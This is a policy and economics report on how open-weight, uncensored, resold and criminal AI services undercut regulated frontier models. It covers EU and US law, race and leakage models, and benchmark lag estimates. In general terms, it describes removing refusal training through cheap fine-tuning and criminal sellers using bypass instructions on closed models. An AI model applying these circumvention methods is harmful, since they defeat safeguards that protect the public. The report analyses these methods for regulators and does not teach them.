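# How Unregulated, Black-Market and Open-Weight AI Models Compete with Regulated Frontier Models

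## Which AI models are regulated and which are not

Regulation of advanced artificial intelligence mostly requires developers to test and document their models, report serious incidents and keep certain customers out. These duties bind companies that a government can fine or shut out of its market, but not everyone who can supply a capable model. Anyone can download some very good models for free, middlemen resell access to models without the developers' agreement, and criminals rent out their own chatbots. A customer who finds the regulated product too slow, too expensive or too likely to refuse requests can use one of these alternatives instead. How far that weakens the rules depends on how good the alternatives are and who uses them.

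### Weights, and why a published model stays published

A language model is a program plus a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold whatever the model has learned. Training, the expensive part, adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without asking anyone's permission.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The leading ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers can use the models only through an app or a paid interface. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can refuse it, record it or close the account that sent it.

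The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open-source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of these releases leave out the training data and training pipeline. Outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it. (Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights, co-wrote that framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so its warnings don't come from opponents of openness.)

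Developers use the word "safeguards" for three things: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them. Refusal training is built into the weights, but a user can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the cost and effort of this as "minimal". Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. An open-weight model without safeguards is called an uncensored model.

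Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, because each download is a complete working copy that its owner can post again if the original page disappears. When Anthropic or OpenAI finds a flaw in a closed model, it can fix the model for every customer at once. A fix to published weights reaches only the people who choose to install it, and the developer cannot see who they are or what they are doing with the model.

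This freedom has limits. The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Many users instead rent an open-weight model from a cloud company, which can add filters and close accounts much as a closed developer would. People also have ordinary reasons to want the weights, such as keeping confidential data on their own premises, adapting a model to a language the big companies neglect, or studying how it works.

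### Four ways around a regulated model

A model is regulated if its developer has to follow safety, testing or access rules in practice. It is unregulated if no such rule covers it, or if regulators cannot enforce the rules against its developer or user. For example, a law can cover a foreign developer but be unenforceable abroad. A user who wants to avoid a regulated frontier model has four alternatives.

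| Alternative | Who supplies it | Which rule, if any, the supplier or user breaks | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful open-weight model | Developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Nvidia, plus cloud companies that host the models | Usually none | The host, or nobody if users run their own copy |
| Uncensored model | Anyone who retrains a published model and posts the result | Often none, sometimes the licence | The host, or nobody |
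| Resold access to a closed model | Resale services | The developer's terms or regional limits, and criminal law if the accounts are stolen | The developer, if it identifies the account |
| Service built for crime | Criminal sellers | Criminal law | Police, and any host or developer the seller depends on |

The first alternative is the lawful commercial market for open-weight models, which Chinese laboratories dominate. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which advocates more American releases, describes the Chinese models as the global default and American releases as one-off events that software developers can't plan around. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI host the models for paying customers. A supplier's conduct may still be in dispute. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot, which makes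 the Kimi models, of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and of distillation, meaning that it trained its model on the outputs of stronger American ones. Even if those charges are true, a company that downloads Kimi breaks no rule by doing so.

A model's licence determines whether removing its safeguards breaks a rule. Common software licences cover copying and redistribution but do not restrict how the software is used, so they permit the removal. Some developers prohibit certain uses in their terms, but these prohibitions have little force. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence ruled out military use but whose models were allegedly used in Chinese military work. One person can also remove the safeguards for many others, since the modified copy is as easy to share as the original.

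Resold access differs because the user gets the regulated model itself. A resale service opens or buys accounts with a developer of closed models and forwards its customers' requests through them, often for people in countries the developer doesn't serve. Chinese and technical sources also call these services "transfer stations", "relays" or "shadow APIs". This is a grey market, because the product is lawful but the sale breaks the developer's terms or regional limits. Refusal training and filters still apply, because requests go through the developer's servers. Monitoring is less effective, because thousands of people may appear to the developer as a single customer.

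The black market consists of AI services that are illegal or made for crime, such as a chatbot that its seller advertises for writing fraudulent emails or malicious code. The seller can offer this without its own model, by running an uncensored model on rented machines or by passing requests to a closed model with instructions that bypass its refusals. A criminal service is therefore weak evidence that a criminal model exists, and its customers may be paying for something they could get free elsewhere.

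Governments can enforce AI rules on chip makers and sellers, cloud companies, developers, hosting sites, resellers or users. The option left to them is different for each alternative to regulated frontier models. Most rules now in force apply to developers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of these laws. It covers general-purpose models made available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* roughly defines these as models that took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. The provider is whoever first makes the model available in the EU under its own name, whether as a download or a paid service.

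Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*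 (2026) lists the risks as including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control.

Open models get a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open-source, there is no charge for the model, and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, the provider is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Systemic-risk models get no exemption, so providers of strong open-weight models have the same legal duties as providers of closed ones.

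On paper, then, the EU's rules cover open-weight models. But the compute threshold is only a proxy for ability, so a developer that reaches similar ability with less training, perhaps through distillation, avoids the presumption unless the Commission steps in. People who modify a model are also mostly out of scope. As the Commission reads the rules, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10^25 line, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, over thirty times the threshold for a general-purpose model. Removing safeguards takes far less, so someone who makes an uncensored version of a model will almost never have any of these duties.

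Open-weight models are also hard to withdraw. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents and access to the model, order the developer to fix problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching off the service, but once it has published the weights, it can do little more than take down the web page that offers them.

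Enforcement is at an early stage. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October, while the Commission was still reading the replies, that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not named any recipients, and a request is not a finding of wrongdoing. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change model providers' duties. It also bans,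 from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

Openness does give regulators one advantage, since outside testers need a company's cooperation to examine a closed model but not an open-weight one. The EU's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure machines, without having negotiated special access with their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026).

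### The United States

Federal policy in the United States relies on cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes compulsory licensing or approval. The order also directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whichever model they used.

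The order does not distinguish between open and closed models; that distinction came with the voluntary testing framework, which officials presented to AI companies on 4 August. News reports agree that open-weight models are exempt, but they describe the exemption differently. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, refers to open models from US companies, as does the trade paper DigiTimes. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, reports that officials told companies their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), a POLITICO story, reports, without distinguishing between countries, that the policy would not apply to open models.

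A single blanket exemption is the most likely reading, since it would make all of these reports true. It is hard to be sure because the reporters relied on anonymous sources and the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The exemption for open models matters even though the review is voluntary. Ramkumar reported that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems came to light afterwards, and that OpenAI had delayed its latest tools while the administration finished the framework. Any burden of delay falls on American companies with closed models. The exemption also leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most, because nobody can change the outcome after they are released. The administration says it wants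 American open models to flourish. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. A voluntary American programme was also never likely to bind a laboratory in Beijing.

The US government has since added another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that it creates no legal requirement. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on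 Thursday* (2026). In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the government's own testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government also has binding powers, and in June its export controls briefly took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide.

States have gone further in writing binding law. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that New York and California were among those passing laws on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state,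 and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is also aimed at large developers. Because California's thresholds are based on compute and revenue, developers that publish their models' weights are not exempt. However, a state attorney general will find it much easier to collect a penalty from a developer in California than from one in China.

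### What the evidence has to answer

Suppose a rule makes regulated models slower to arrive, dearer, or less willing to help. How many users move, and to what?

Leakage is the share of an activity that moves out of a rule's reach because of the rule. Climate economists use the term for factories that move abroad to escape a carbon price. If a new safeguard stopped 100 harmful requests at a closed model and 30 of them reappeared on downloaded models, leakage would be 30 percent, and the rule would have prevented the other 70 unless those users had found another route. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The shorter the lag, the less performance users give up by switching to an open-weight model.

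The effect of users leaving regulated models also depends partly on who leaves. A manufacturer that switches to an open-weight model on Amazon's servers can still be identified and cut off, but a fraudster running an uncensored copy at home can't. The same leakage also damages some rules more than others. A rule that protects millions of ordinary consumers can lose 30 percent of them and still be well worth having, while a rule meant to keep a few people from building a weapon may fail if a single capable person leaves.

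## What economic and game-theory models predict

### When a user leaves

Leakage begins with a user comparing two deals. By staying with the regulated model, the user gets the value of its work minus its price, and minus whatever the rule costs them in waiting, paperwork or refused requests. By leaving, they get the value of the open-weight model's work minus its price, and minus the trouble of switching. They leave when

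*cost of the rule > lead in value − gap in price + cost of switching*

Suppose a task is worth $100 to a user if the regulated model does it, at a price of $2.75, and $80 if an open-weight model does it, at $0.95. The user comes out $97.25 ahead with the regulated model and $79.05 ahead with the open one, so the rule can cost them up to $18.20 per task before they switch, and more if switching takes effort. For a routine task worth $3.00 from the regulated model and $2.90 from the open one, the gains are $0.25 and $1.95. This user would choose the open model even without the rule, so their departure isn't leakage.

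The figures are illustrative, but the same calculation works for any prices. If the open-weight model improves until its work on the first task is worth $95, the user will accept only $3.20 of regulatory cost. An unchanged rule that drives no users away this year may drive some away next year if the capability lag shrinks.

Refusals work differently from delays and fees because a user whose request is refused gets nothing from the regulated model, however good it is. That user will switch to the open-weight model and get its $79.05 unless switching costs more than that. The open-weight model's lag therefore helps prevent misuse only where that model does the harmful task too badly to be worth using. A lag large enough to keep ordinary businesses on the regulated model may not stop a criminal from switching.

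### The race between developers

Developers face a similar choice between following safety rules and working faster without them. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model this choice as a game in *To regulate or not*. In each round, two developers split a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. With probability *p*, others find out that the unsafe developer has skipped the safety rules, and it earns nothing in that round because nobody will use its product.

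With *b* = 10, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, one round pays the following:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 4 | 3 + 6*p* |
| Developer is unsafe | 6(1 − *p*) | 5(1 − *p*²) |

Suppose the market is worth 10 and safety costs 1. Two safe developers each earn 4, which is half the market minus the safety cost. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes 60% of the market, or 6, unless it is found out, in which case it earns nothing. If *p* is the chance of being found out, cutting corners against a safe rival is more profitable when 6(1 − *p*) is greater than 4, which is true when *p* is below one third. Against an unsafe rival the threshold is lower, at about 0.27, because a safe developer gets the whole market whenever its rival is found out.

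If *p* is zero, two unsafe developers earn 5 each and two safe ones earn 4. Within a single round, safety only lowers a developer's earnings. Han and colleagues added a risk of accident to the full race, which can make safety worthwhile. A safe developer needs *W* rounds to finish, an unsafe one needs only *W*/*s*, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*. But a developer that cuts corners throughout has a probability *d* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

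When the finish is close and the prize is much larger than the income from each round, the results depend only on the speed advantage of unsafe development, *s*, and the probability of disaster, *d*. Two unsafe developers reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *d*. Both are better off safe if *d* is more than 1 − 1/*s*. For safety to spread by imitation, *d* must be more than 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize. At *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The first is a probability of disaster, and it matches the one-third probability of detection above only by coincidence. Between the two thresholds, all the developers would gain if everyone were safe, but imitation makes everyone unsafe.

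Neither threshold depends on detection, because a developer that is found out loses only one round's income, which is small next to the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version in which the developer lost its income in later rounds too, and the result for short races was the same. In a short race, a regulator would have to take away the prize or slow the unsafe developer down. Slowing it down helps only modestly, since cutting *s* from 1.5 to 1.1 lowers the upper threshold from 78 to 70 percent.

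Detection matters much more in a long race, where the prize is so distant that income from each round determines which strategy does better. With the numbers in the table, a developer that is always safe does better than one that is always unsafe once *p* reaches about 0.30, even if accidents never happen. Without detection, the always-safe developer does better only if the probability of disaster is above 36 percent. For a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move, the threshold is only 10 percent. A law that binds one developer but not its foreign competitor prevents the first from responding to unsafe development with its own, so it must use the always-safe strategy, the weaker of the two.

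Han and colleagues also concluded that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, where accidents are unlikely. That advice depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average payoff. They extended the game to include disasters that hurt rival developers, but it leaves out customers and bystanders. If outsiders bear part of the damage, safety becomes worthwhile at lower accident risks than their thresholds suggest.

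### What detection means for a developer out of reach

In the game, *p* is the probability that a developer who cuts corners is discovered and loses its income as a result. If all of a company's customers live under the regulator's jurisdiction, discovery normally leads to that loss. For a foreign developer of open-weight models, it may not. Public weights make discovery fairly easy, but the regulator can threaten only what the developer earns in the regulator's own market. If that is 30 percent of revenue, a developer certain to be discovered still keeps 70 percent of 6, or 4.2, which is more than the 4 it would earn by being safe.

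An anonymous person who posts an uncensored model has a *p* close to zero and often no revenue to lose, so a fine proportional to sales won't influence them. The game describes them poorly because they aren't racing anyone for a market.

More rivals make the problem worse. In a short race with five developers instead of two, imitation favours safety only if the probability of disaster is above 94 percent, because it is more likely that at least one developer will be willing to cut corners and win. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes a working paper on the race to artificial general intelligence that favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room to work on safety as well as new abilities. Governments can do that with companies they license or fund, but not easily with laboratories abroad that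 publish their weights.

How safely developers behave in the race also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the race on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour was much rarer than in a population where everyone competes with everyone. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole field by acting on a well-connected minority. This is the best theoretical case for rules that cover only the biggest developers, but it requires the others to imitate them. An open-weight developer that wins customers by being cheap and permissive could become the one that others copy.

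Voluntary agreements are another option. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a short race in which developers decide beforehand whether to promise safety. If a developer promises and then cuts corners, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that never promises can take risks freely. In the simulations, this did more for safety than punishment alone where safety was in the developers' common interest, and it avoided penalising risk-taking where the danger was low. But the scheme depends on punishing those who break their word, which the American companies' September accord does not do. Also, in the main version of the game, developers willing to promise safety behave safely only towards others who have promised, and cut corners when they face a competitor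 that won't.

### Safety rules on downstream firms

The race game has one kind of developer, but many AI products involve two firms, one that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) asked which of the two a regulator should target.

The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the general developer, the downstream firm or both. The two firms then agree how to divide the revenue. The general developer raises the product's safety to some level, and the downstream firm can raise it further. Revenue rises in proportion to the final safety level, while each firm's cost rises with the square of its own contribution, so each further improvement costs a firm more than the one before.

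In the simplest case, with every cost and revenue parameter set to 1 and the revenue split evenly, each firm contributes 0.25 to safety if there is no rule. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875. If the regulator requires the downstream firm to reach 0.49, the general developer can stop spending on safety, because the downstream firm must make up the difference. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the downstream firm pays for all the safety work and barely breaks even. Final safety falls slightly, to 0.49. With a weaker requirement of 0.38, the general developer still gains by contributing nothing, and safety falls to 0.38. Below 0.375, the general developer is better off ignoring the rule, and above 0.50, the rule can't reduce safety.

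Laufer and colleagues proved that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the downstream firm backfires in this way. But in the same game, a minimum of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the downstream firm doubles safety to 1 and raises each firm's profit to 0.25. Both firms would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to follow through, and the rule makes their promises credible.

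Weak rules can backfire when a government can reach the firms deploying a foreign open-weight model but not its developer. This may not apply if the developer gives its weights away and takes no share of downstream revenue. Such a developer has no income from the model to protect, so in this game it puts nothing into safety with or without the rule. Backfiring is more of a worry for closed models and for open-weight developers with paid licences. The game also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which is reasonable for a hospital but wrong for someone who wants help with fraud. And the downstream firm has only one supplier, so it can't respond to a rule by switching to another model.

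### Rules that change what developers publish

Rules can also affect the supply of open-weight models, because the European and American exemptions for openness both give developers a reason to publish. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) worked out how strong that reason has to be for them to do so in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.

Their game again has a general developer and a downstream firm. The regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty for any model that falls short. The penalty stands for the cost of all the duties that an open model escapes. The firms bargain over revenue, the developer chooses how open to be, and the downstream firm then improves the model, which is easier the more open it is. Opening a model costs the developer money for documentation and release as well as revenue it could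 have charged for. In return it gains reputation and no longer has to pay for running the model on its users' behalf. The developer keeps its model closed if

*penalty < openness threshold × (release cost + revenue given up − reputation gained − running costs saved)*

where the amounts in brackets are those for a completely open model. If they are 2, 6, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, any penalty below 3 fails to open the model. The developer simply pays it, and nobody gains.

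The amounts in the brackets grow with the model's quality, so the same penalty may lead a developer to open a weak model but keep a strong one closed. For weak models, Qiu and colleagues found rules that raised both firms' profits and improved the final product. For strong models, rules could at most help the downstream firm at the developer's expense. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer withdraws from the market.

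On this reasoning, exemptions for openness should mostly add to the supply of second-rank open-weight models, which compete for routine tasks, and should rarely persuade the leading laboratories to publish their best work. This prediction holds only if the exemption is valuable to developers. The EU's exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it gives their developers no incentive to be open. In the American framework, the only penalty is the delay of a voluntary review or the embarrassment of refusing it. Qiu and colleagues treat openness as good in itself and acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. They also leave out competition between developers, which may explain the publication of weights better than any rule does.

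### Illegal goods

Bans raise a different question, which economists have studied mostly through drugs. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, derived what a competitive illegal seller has to charge:

*price = (production cost + evasion cost) × (1 + odds) + odds × penalty*

The odds are the probability that the authorities catch the seller divided by the probability that they don't. Evasion covers hiding, bribery, less efficient production and doing without courts to enforce contracts. The price rises because some goods never reach a buyer and because sellers who escape must earn enough to make up for the risk of punishment.

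The formula fits resale services quite well. Suppose a reseller pays the developer's $2.75 per task and spends $0.50 on disguising its accounts. The developer catches and cuts off one task in five, so the odds of being caught are 0.25. With no further penalty, the reseller must charge about $4.06. A customer in a blocked country whose task is worth $100 will pay that, since they keep $95.94, compared with $79.05 using the open-weight model. The reseller loses this customer only if its price passes $20.95, which would require the developer to catch about 84 percent of resold tasks. The customer with the $3.00 task won't use the reseller. So resold access should attract people with demanding work, and open-weight models should take the rest. A reseller with stolen accounts has almost no production cost and may charge less than the developer.

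For a downloaded model, the formula gives a price near zero, apart from the cost of running it, because copying costs almost nothing and few people need to hide. Confiscation helps make drugs expensive because somebody has to grow, refine and smuggle more cocaine to replace a seized shipment. It doesn't have this effect on downloaded models because the owner can download another copy.

The effect of tougher enforcement depends on how strongly buyers respond to the higher prices it causes. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity of demand for drugs at about −0.5, though estimates vary widely. At that elasticity, a 10 percent price rise cuts use by about 5 percent and increases total spending on drugs, so tougher enforcement draws more resources into the trade even as consumption falls. They calculate that a war on drugs is then worthwhile only if the harm that drug use does to others is more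 than twice its value to users. Most uses of AI do no such harm, which is an argument against banning whole categories of model to stop a few uses.

Demand for any one illegal AI service is probably more elastic than demand for drugs, because it has close substitutes. A developer that closes resellers' accounts may therefore shrink their business cheaply. But the illegal activity may continue if customers move to another reseller or to an open-weight model, and a regulator who watches only the original resellers could mistake this displacement for success.

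Becker and colleagues also compared a ban with a tax on a legal product. They argue that the tax can cut consumption further, because the government only has to keep illegal sellers' costs above the legal price including the tax. A safety rule on a regulated AI model is like such a tax. Punishing illegal drug sellers raises their costs, which would let a government tax legal drugs without driving buyers to the black market. Open-weight models that are legal and free to copy face no such punishment, so a regulated model can keep its users only if its quality and convenience make up for the safety rules. Prohibition also changed who supplied alcohol in the United States. Most of the legal producers left the industry, and people who were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. A ban on open-weight models might likewise remove the suppliers most willing to cooperate with a government.

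### What pollution leakage adds

Unlike drug law, which covers every seller in the country, AI rules often exempt some suppliers by design. Economists have studied this kind of incomplete regulation in pollution control. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2009) modeled a carbon price on California's electricity that exempted power plants in other states. The simulated policy achieved about one third of the emissions reductions of a rule covering all plants, at more than twice the cost per ton. Exempt plants supplied part of the power without paying the carbon price that Californian plants paid.

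The size of the loss varies by industry. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative estimate of 25 to 30 percent for steel under the EU's emissions trading scheme, and much more if steelmakers do not become cleaner. Leakage is high when buyers see the exempt product as a good substitute and exempt suppliers can expand cheaply. It is lower when moving the product is expensive or when the rule also covers imports. The EU's AI Act resembles a rule that covers imports, while the American exemption for open-weight models is closer to Fowlie's simulation.

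AI has few of the frictions that limit leakage in heavy industry. A foreign steelmaker must build a furnace before it can take over a rival's customers, and then pay to ship the steel. Model weights can be copied without building a new plant, and a software company can often switch models by editing a few lines of code. The main friction in AI is the capability lag. The need for computing power adds some friction too, because the largest open-weight models are expensive to run and a supplier needs more chips to serve more customers.

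Leakage of harm can also be much worse than leakage of activity. Suppose people send 100 harmful requests to a closed model and its safeguards let 20 through. A new identity check halves the success rate among those who stay, but 30 of the 100 requests move to an uncensored model. Seven of the remaining 70 succeed. If the uncensored model can do half of the tasks it receives, another 15 succeed, and the total rises from 20 to 22. If it can do only a quarter of them, the total falls to between 14 and 15. Leakage of activity is 30 percent in both cases, so whether the check reduces harm depends on how capable the uncensored model is. The calculation also assumes that all requests are equally likely to move, but people the closed model has already refused have the strongest reason to switch.

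### What theory leaves to measurement

All of these theories need numbers from outside sources. The switching calculation needs the capability lag for particular tasks, because an average score across many tests could hide a lead worth $20 on one task and 10 cents on another. It also needs the prices that users really pay, including for resold access. The race game's prediction depends on whether *p* is above or below roughly one third, and for a developer abroad, determining that requires knowing how much it would lose if it were caught. Enforcement records give only part of the answer, since they leave out people who weren't caught.

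Users' willingness to switch is the hardest factor to observe. Becker and colleagues had no reliable estimate even for drugs, because data on illegal prices and quantities are scarce. Researchers can study what users do when a government or developer cuts them off, but users may respond differently to a sudden ban than to a gradual rise in cost.

Usage data can also understate a model's influence. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) analyses a game in which a regulator chooses market rules based on the AI models available to traders. Releasing one more model can change which rule the regulator prefers, and so who profits, even if nobody ends up using the new model. Similarly, an open-weight model with a tiny market share may deter a government from tightening its rules for fear of driving users to that model. Download counts would miss this effect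 because logs record only the combination of models and rules that actually occurred.

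## Benchmark measurements of the capability gap

### From scores to months

How much users give up by leaving a regulated model depends on the capability lag, which researchers estimate from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as exam questions or software bugs to repair, with a scoring rule. Researchers give the same problems to many models and compare the scores. An index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number.

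An open-weight model's lag can be measured as the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag using the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, came out on 16 June 2026 and scored 51. The first closed model to reach that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months. The best closed model in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

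GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind in time and 9 points behind in score, and these two gaps can change independently. If Anthropic had released a model that scored 70 the next day, the gap in points would have grown to 19 while the lag stayed at 3.4 months. If nobody had released anything until mid-September, the gap in points would have stayed at 9 while the lag grew to 6.4 months. The gap in points matters most to someone choosing among the models available now, while the lag matters to someone preparing for a dangerous ability to become free to download.

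yaroslavvb tracked 324 open-weight models and computed a lag only for the 23 that beat every open-weight model before them, as of the day each came out. This gives the shortest lag each model ever has, because the lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. The smallest on record is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the largest is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

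### Three months, four months or six

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of about three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 index points. In May 2026 it reported an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points for 1 January to 28 May.

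The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method. In 2025, it plotted the best closed and best open scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two curves. In 2026, for each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

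The measured lag depends a lot on what counts as significantly better. Index scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It used a generous rule that treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's index score itself to be higher, the average lag was six months.

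The two rules can give very different lags for the same model. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025 with 153.5, so the lag under the strict rule is five months. Under the other rule, if the resampling can't separate Kimi from GPT-5.2 Pro, the best closed model of December at 154.2, the lag starts on 5 February, when better closed models came out, and is about two and a half months.

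The gap in points is a check on the gap in months. According to Epoch AI, the best closed score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) in September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress. Six months is probably the better estimate of the lag for a user who wants equal performance. Four months is roughly how long closed models have been ahead by more than the noise in the scores.

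### One model, six lags

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lags behind closed models range from just over three months to nearly seven. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers hacking, software, science and mathematics. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses four benchmarks on which models act as agents, taking many steps on their own.

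| Tester | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Four agent benchmarks | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI | All its subjects combined | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
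| AISI | Long simulated attacks on a network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

Z.AI claimed in its announcement that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. CAISI disagreed, finding that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old, on a programming test CAISI had written itself.

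### Why the figures differ

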